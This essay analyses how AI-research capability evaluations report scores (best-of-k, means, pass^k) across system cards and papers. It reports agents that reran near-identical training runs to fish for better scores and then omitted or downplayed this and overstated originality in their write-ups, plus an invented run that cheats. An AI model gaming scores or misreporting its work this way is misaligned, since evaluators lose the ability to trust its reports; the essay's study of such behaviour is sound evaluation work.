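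Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. It achieved only 15% at equal training time and without counting gains from rerunning the same method.

The headline figure of 15% is the better of two models' results, so it is a best-of-k score with a very small k. A larger k is hardly realistic for such a task, because 64 attempts would use 192,000 GPU-hours and each would produce a long write-up for an expert to examine.

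The agents also used best-of-k selection in their own work. When they made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Keeping the best of eight runs of a useless method gives an apparent gain of 1.42 standard deviations of the noise between runs. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, so c was high where p was low.

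Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Implementing a known idea was therefore still difficult, and more attempts at coming up with ideas would not have made it easier.

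### Do scores predict uplift?

The closest test of whether higher scores lead to more output comes from ordinary software development. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable, and for about two and a half weeks its users had to return to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard wrote a paper treating this as a natural experiment. Pipeline Mag's summary, *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), reports that the share of proposed code changes that developers merged barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 also brought no reliable increase in merged work, whereas starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

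If human review limits how much code a team merges, this result is expected, since a better model doesn't give reviewers more hours. But the older model may also have been good enough for most everyday changes, in which case a higher-scoring model would make little difference. The evidence is observational and covers a short period, and merged changes are a crude measure of value. It also compares models by their general benchmark standing and does not separate best-of-k from single-run scores.

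No study appears to have correlated best-of-k or single-run scores with measured uplift. The argument that best-of-k suits work that is easy to check, and single-run scores suit work that needs expert review, therefore rests on the cost calculation and indirect evidence. METR's pilot could not have tested this argument because it included only two models, so any score on which Fable 5 is ahead would match the result. An experiment with around ten models could test it if some of them had similar single-run scores but different best-of-k scores, and if participants worked on one task with an automatic score and another that only an expert can judge.

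## Choosing which figure to report, and reading other people's

No experiment has yet shown which score best predicts uplift, so an evaluator has to choose a figure that suits the decision at hand:

| Decision | Suitable figure | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out a dangerous capability | Best-of-k, with the strongest selector available | k, run length and a check of the winning run |
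| Predicting what a user will get | Selected score | The selector, and the cost of the runs and of choosing |
| Comparing two models | Mean over many runs of the same tasks | Runs per task, and an interval for the difference |
| Planning unattended work | Pass^k | The threshold for success |

The choice of figure can change how large a difference between models looks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Irregular, a security company that gave two models ten long hacking scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of them at least once and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, but their average success rates were 59% and 27%, a more than twofold difference. A defender who has to worry about any successful attack needs the number of scenarios solved at least once, while someone comparing the models needs the average success rates.

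Pass^k suits a job that repeats, such as retraining the same model every night. For a batch of different tasks, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their separate success rates, if failures are independent. If the agent always fails one of the tasks, that chance is zero, even if its average success rate is high.

### What Anthropic reports

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, listed two conditions, either of which would cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. The first is that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that automation is dramatically speeding up AI progress, and Anthropic looks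 for a sustained doubling of the pace as the sign of this.

Neither condition is a benchmark score. Anthropic relied most on its staff's experience working with Mythos 5.1, which did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic had stopped running its older automated research tasks because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

CoBench, a newer internal test, does produce a score. The model receives Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

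The text doesn't state the number of runs per problem or whether the score is a mean or a maximum. A best-of-k score below 85% would be stronger evidence that the model can't replace staff than a mean below 85%, because even the best runs would have fallen short. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have ended its investigations sooner, but without the run count, a reader can't tell whether the difference in scores could be due to chance.

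Anthropic reports a biology test in the same card much more fully. A chart shows all eight attempts by each model under each test condition, so a reader can work out the mean, the median and best-of-k for any k up to eight.

A published interval may reflect the choice of benchmarks rather than variation between runs. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00) and Opus 5 scores 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11). It calculates the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals therefore don't show how much the scores would change if the models repeated the same benchmarks. They may also understate the effect of benchmark choice, because for a simple average, random 80% subsets vary only half as much as fresh samples of benchmarks would.

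METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. The model was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model, but below expert level at open-ended research and at judging arguments. METR concluded that it probably couldn't "fully and reliably" automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR's published summary contains no scores or run counts.

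As models outgrow the tests, the evidence shifts from scores to judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Most of the autonomy tests were saturated, and much of the remaining evidence was not public. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a survey used in the argument.

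### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI still runs automated tests of whether its models could speed up AI research. It used five for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments | Share of faults solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Speed against a baseline, with correct outputs |
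| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | Share of training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Train a base model further for one benchmark in five hours | 0 for the base model, 1 for a professionally trained version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Enter 72 machine learning competitions | Percentile among strong solutions |

The text doesn't state how many runs produced these results, or whether they are means or maxima. The score itself sometimes offers a clue. Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, which is 32 of 41 faults. This would fit one attempt per fault, or a rule that counts a fault as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. An average over several attempts usually wouldn't equal a whole number of faults.

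OpenAI reports that 78.05% is below its indicative threshold for "High" capability. If Astra made only one attempt at each fault, its pass@8 could be above that threshold. The result is more reassuring if Astra made several attempts and any success counted.

The scoring rules also limit what the averages can show. On NanoGPT, a run that slows training scores 0, the same as a run that changes nothing, so the mean doesn't reflect how much bad runs slow training. The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it makes training 3.6 times as fast. Because that score is a maximum, an agent's mean should be harder to raise to that level than to the level of an average person's result.

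OpenAI labels its hacking tests more clearly. For SRE-Bench, in which models analyse compiled programs, it reports both pass@1 and pass@4 and adds up the tokens used in all four attempts. For ExploitBench, it combines partial successes from five attempts at each task. The combined score can be higher than any single attempt's, because different attempts may complete different steps.

Even the word "maximum" can be unclear. OpenAI reports "the maximum result" on a protein prediction test but doesn't say whether that is the result of the best run or of the best version of the model.

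Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine learning research as one of four areas of severe risk. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels for it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this version also adds lower "tracked" levels, which trigger assessment and proportionate mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. The framework's table of contents lists a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, but only critical levels for machine learning research. Best-of-k scores would suit a tracked level, since its purpose is to catch a risk early.

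In 2025, Google explained how it scored Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview on ordinary benchmarks. All scores were pass@1, with no voting or parallel attempts unless stated otherwise, and Google averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks. A similar two-sentence explanation would settle most of the questions raised by the research tests.

### Whether a safety test should use the best run

The main argument for using the maximum is that an AI developer can make far more attempts than an evaluator. Suppose an agent finds a major improvement in one of every 1,000 attempts, so its average score makes it look harmless. A developer who makes 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success, and can identify it using internal measures such as training loss or program speed. The developer can then use the improvement in every later model.

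Developers can also get better results than a standard test shows. To build the scale for MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI first ran a harness that uses extra computing power to produce strong solutions, then scored models without it. The published percentile is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure the best results OpenAI could get.

Even the best of a few runs can miss a rare success. An evaluator with eight runs has less than a 1% chance of seeing the improvement in this example. At 95% confidence, eight failures in eight runs are compatible with any success rate up to 31%, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failures in a row. When each run lasts hours, the evaluator also has to look at other evidence, such as how close the failed runs came.

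The argument against reporting the maximum is that it can cross a threshold through luck or cheating. Suppose an agent's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. The chance of crossing it is 7% with one run, 42% with eight and 99% with 64. The result then depends more on the evaluator's budget than on the agent. A developer could also avoid crossing the threshold by making fewer runs, so k needs to be fixed before the test. The chance that at least one run involves cheating also grows with k.

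A reasonable compromise is to use the maximum score to decide whether to investigate, but not to settle the outcome. The evaluator reads the log of the best run, scores its result again on fresh data and, if the result is valid, runs the task more times. A false alarm takes up a few hours of reading and computing, while missing a real capability could do far more harm.

Which figure is more relevant also depends on how a company words its threshold. Anthropic's first condition is that a model can replace research staff. That requires dependable work, so a single lucky run is weak evidence that a model meets it. The second condition is faster progress, which can come from a few large successes. High best-of-k scores are more relevant to that condition, although Anthropic tries to measure the acceleration directly.

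### Labels that need a second look

Brilliantov and colleagues, the team from Apple and EPFL, choose which score to report differently on their two benchmarks. Their MLE-bench results are selected scores unless they state otherwise. With GLM 5.2, their single long session won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, using the submission with the best validation score. On NatureBench, the same kind of session beat the published result on 21.7% of tasks, but this figure is based on the best true score reached at any point in the run.

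The appendix defines this measure as the best score within a run, though the table's caption calls it the "oracle-best run", which sounds like the best of several runs. The arithmetic supports the appendix's definition. With 40 tasks, the share of tasks beaten by at least one run would be a multiple of 2.5%. A result of 21.7% must therefore average over runs, and would fit 26 successes in 120 runs, or three runs per task.

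The oracle is less unrealistic on NatureBench than on MLE-bench, because NatureBench agents can look up their true scores and return to their best version. But a researcher with a new problem usually has no such scoring service, so the 62.5% is closer to what a user would get from the agent. The 21.7% applies to users who can measure the true result.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, report the highest medal rate on the complete MLE-bench, 76.0%, for an agent that keeps a list of suspected problems and tests possible solutions. The agent had 48 hours for each of the 75 competitions. With the standard 24 hours it reached 70.7%, equal to the best earlier result. Each figure comes from a single run per competition.

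One run of each of 75 competitions gives a fairly good average, since luck in different competitions partly cancels out. It is much weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the agent keeps improving with more time, because the difference is only four medals, 57 against 53. Suppose 20 competitions are toss-ups and the others always end the same way. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 3.2 medals, and the second run would win at least four more than the first about 13% of the time by chance. The agent beat the median human in 84.0% of competitions with either time budget.

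Their results on PostTrainBench, the full version of OpenAI's post-training test, use three runs. The agent averages 30.69 ± 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 averages 28.56 ± 1.7, but the table doesn't define the ± sign. The difference is about 0.6 standard errors if the sign means a standard error, and about one if it means a standard deviation between runs. Either way, the agent has no clear lead. The agent also had 24 hours on an older GPU, while Opus 4.7 had ten hours on a newer one.

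Benchmarks with similar names can also have different rules. MLE-Bench Revised lets agents make up to three submissions and see their test scores. Chen, Peng and colleagues note that the official leaderboard for the original MLE-bench excludes results that used such feedback. OpenAI's percentiles and the medal rates above therefore measure different things, even though both come from machine learning competitions.

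### A results table for an invented agent

Suppose an agent makes 12 runs at a task where the starting code scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. One run crashes and another cheats. The other ten, in order of their validation scores from lowest to highest, have true scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The cheating run has the highest validation score of all. The evaluator publishes this table:

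| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of runs (n) | 12 |
| Run length | 4 hours |
| Invalid runs | 2, counted as 0 |
| Mean | 0.45 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.69) |
| Median | 0.40 |
| Highest single run | 1.30 |
| Attempts per set (k) | 4 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.90 |
| Selected score from four runs | 0.73 |
| Selector | Highest validation score, after a person rejects cheating runs |
| Cost of a set | $80 for runs and $67 for reading logs |

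There are 12 runs, three times k, so the best-of-4 estimate doesn't rest on a single set of four attempts. It still depends heavily on the highest-scoring run, which scored 1.3. Without that run, best-of-4 would fall from 0.90 to 0.70.

Four runs of four hours give the agent 16 hours in total. Readers need to know this before comparing its score of 0.90 with what a person achieves in four hours.

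Leaving out the two invalid runs would raise the mean to 0.54. The mean and median are close, so the mean gives a fair idea of an ordinary run, which covers a little less than half the distance to the reference solution. But the interval is wide, so an agent with a mean of 0.55 on the same task would not be clearly better.

A team that needs a score of at least 0.3 every night can't use any of these averages. Eight of the 12 runs reach that threshold, which gives a pass^3 of 25%, so three nights in a row would usually include a failure. A safety evaluator would start with the run that scored 1.3, read its log and check whether new runs can reach a similar score.

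The selected score uses the same counting formula as best-of-k, but sorts the runs by validation score instead of true score, with rejected runs at the bottom. Each run's true score then gets the weight for its position. The resulting score of 0.73 recovers 63% of the gain available from perfect selection. Given all 12 runs at once, the selector would pick the run with a true score of 0.5, even though another scored 1.3.

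The cost assumes that each run costs $20 and each log takes half an hour to read, at $100 an hour. The reader starts with the run that has the highest validation score and stops at the first valid one. A third of the sets contain the cheating run, so this takes 1.33 logs on average. If nobody read the logs, the cheating run would be selected in all those sets, and the expected score would be 0.49. Compared with a single run, the three additional runs would cost $60 and raise the expected score by 0.04. Reading the logs costs $67 more and raises the expected score by another 0.24.
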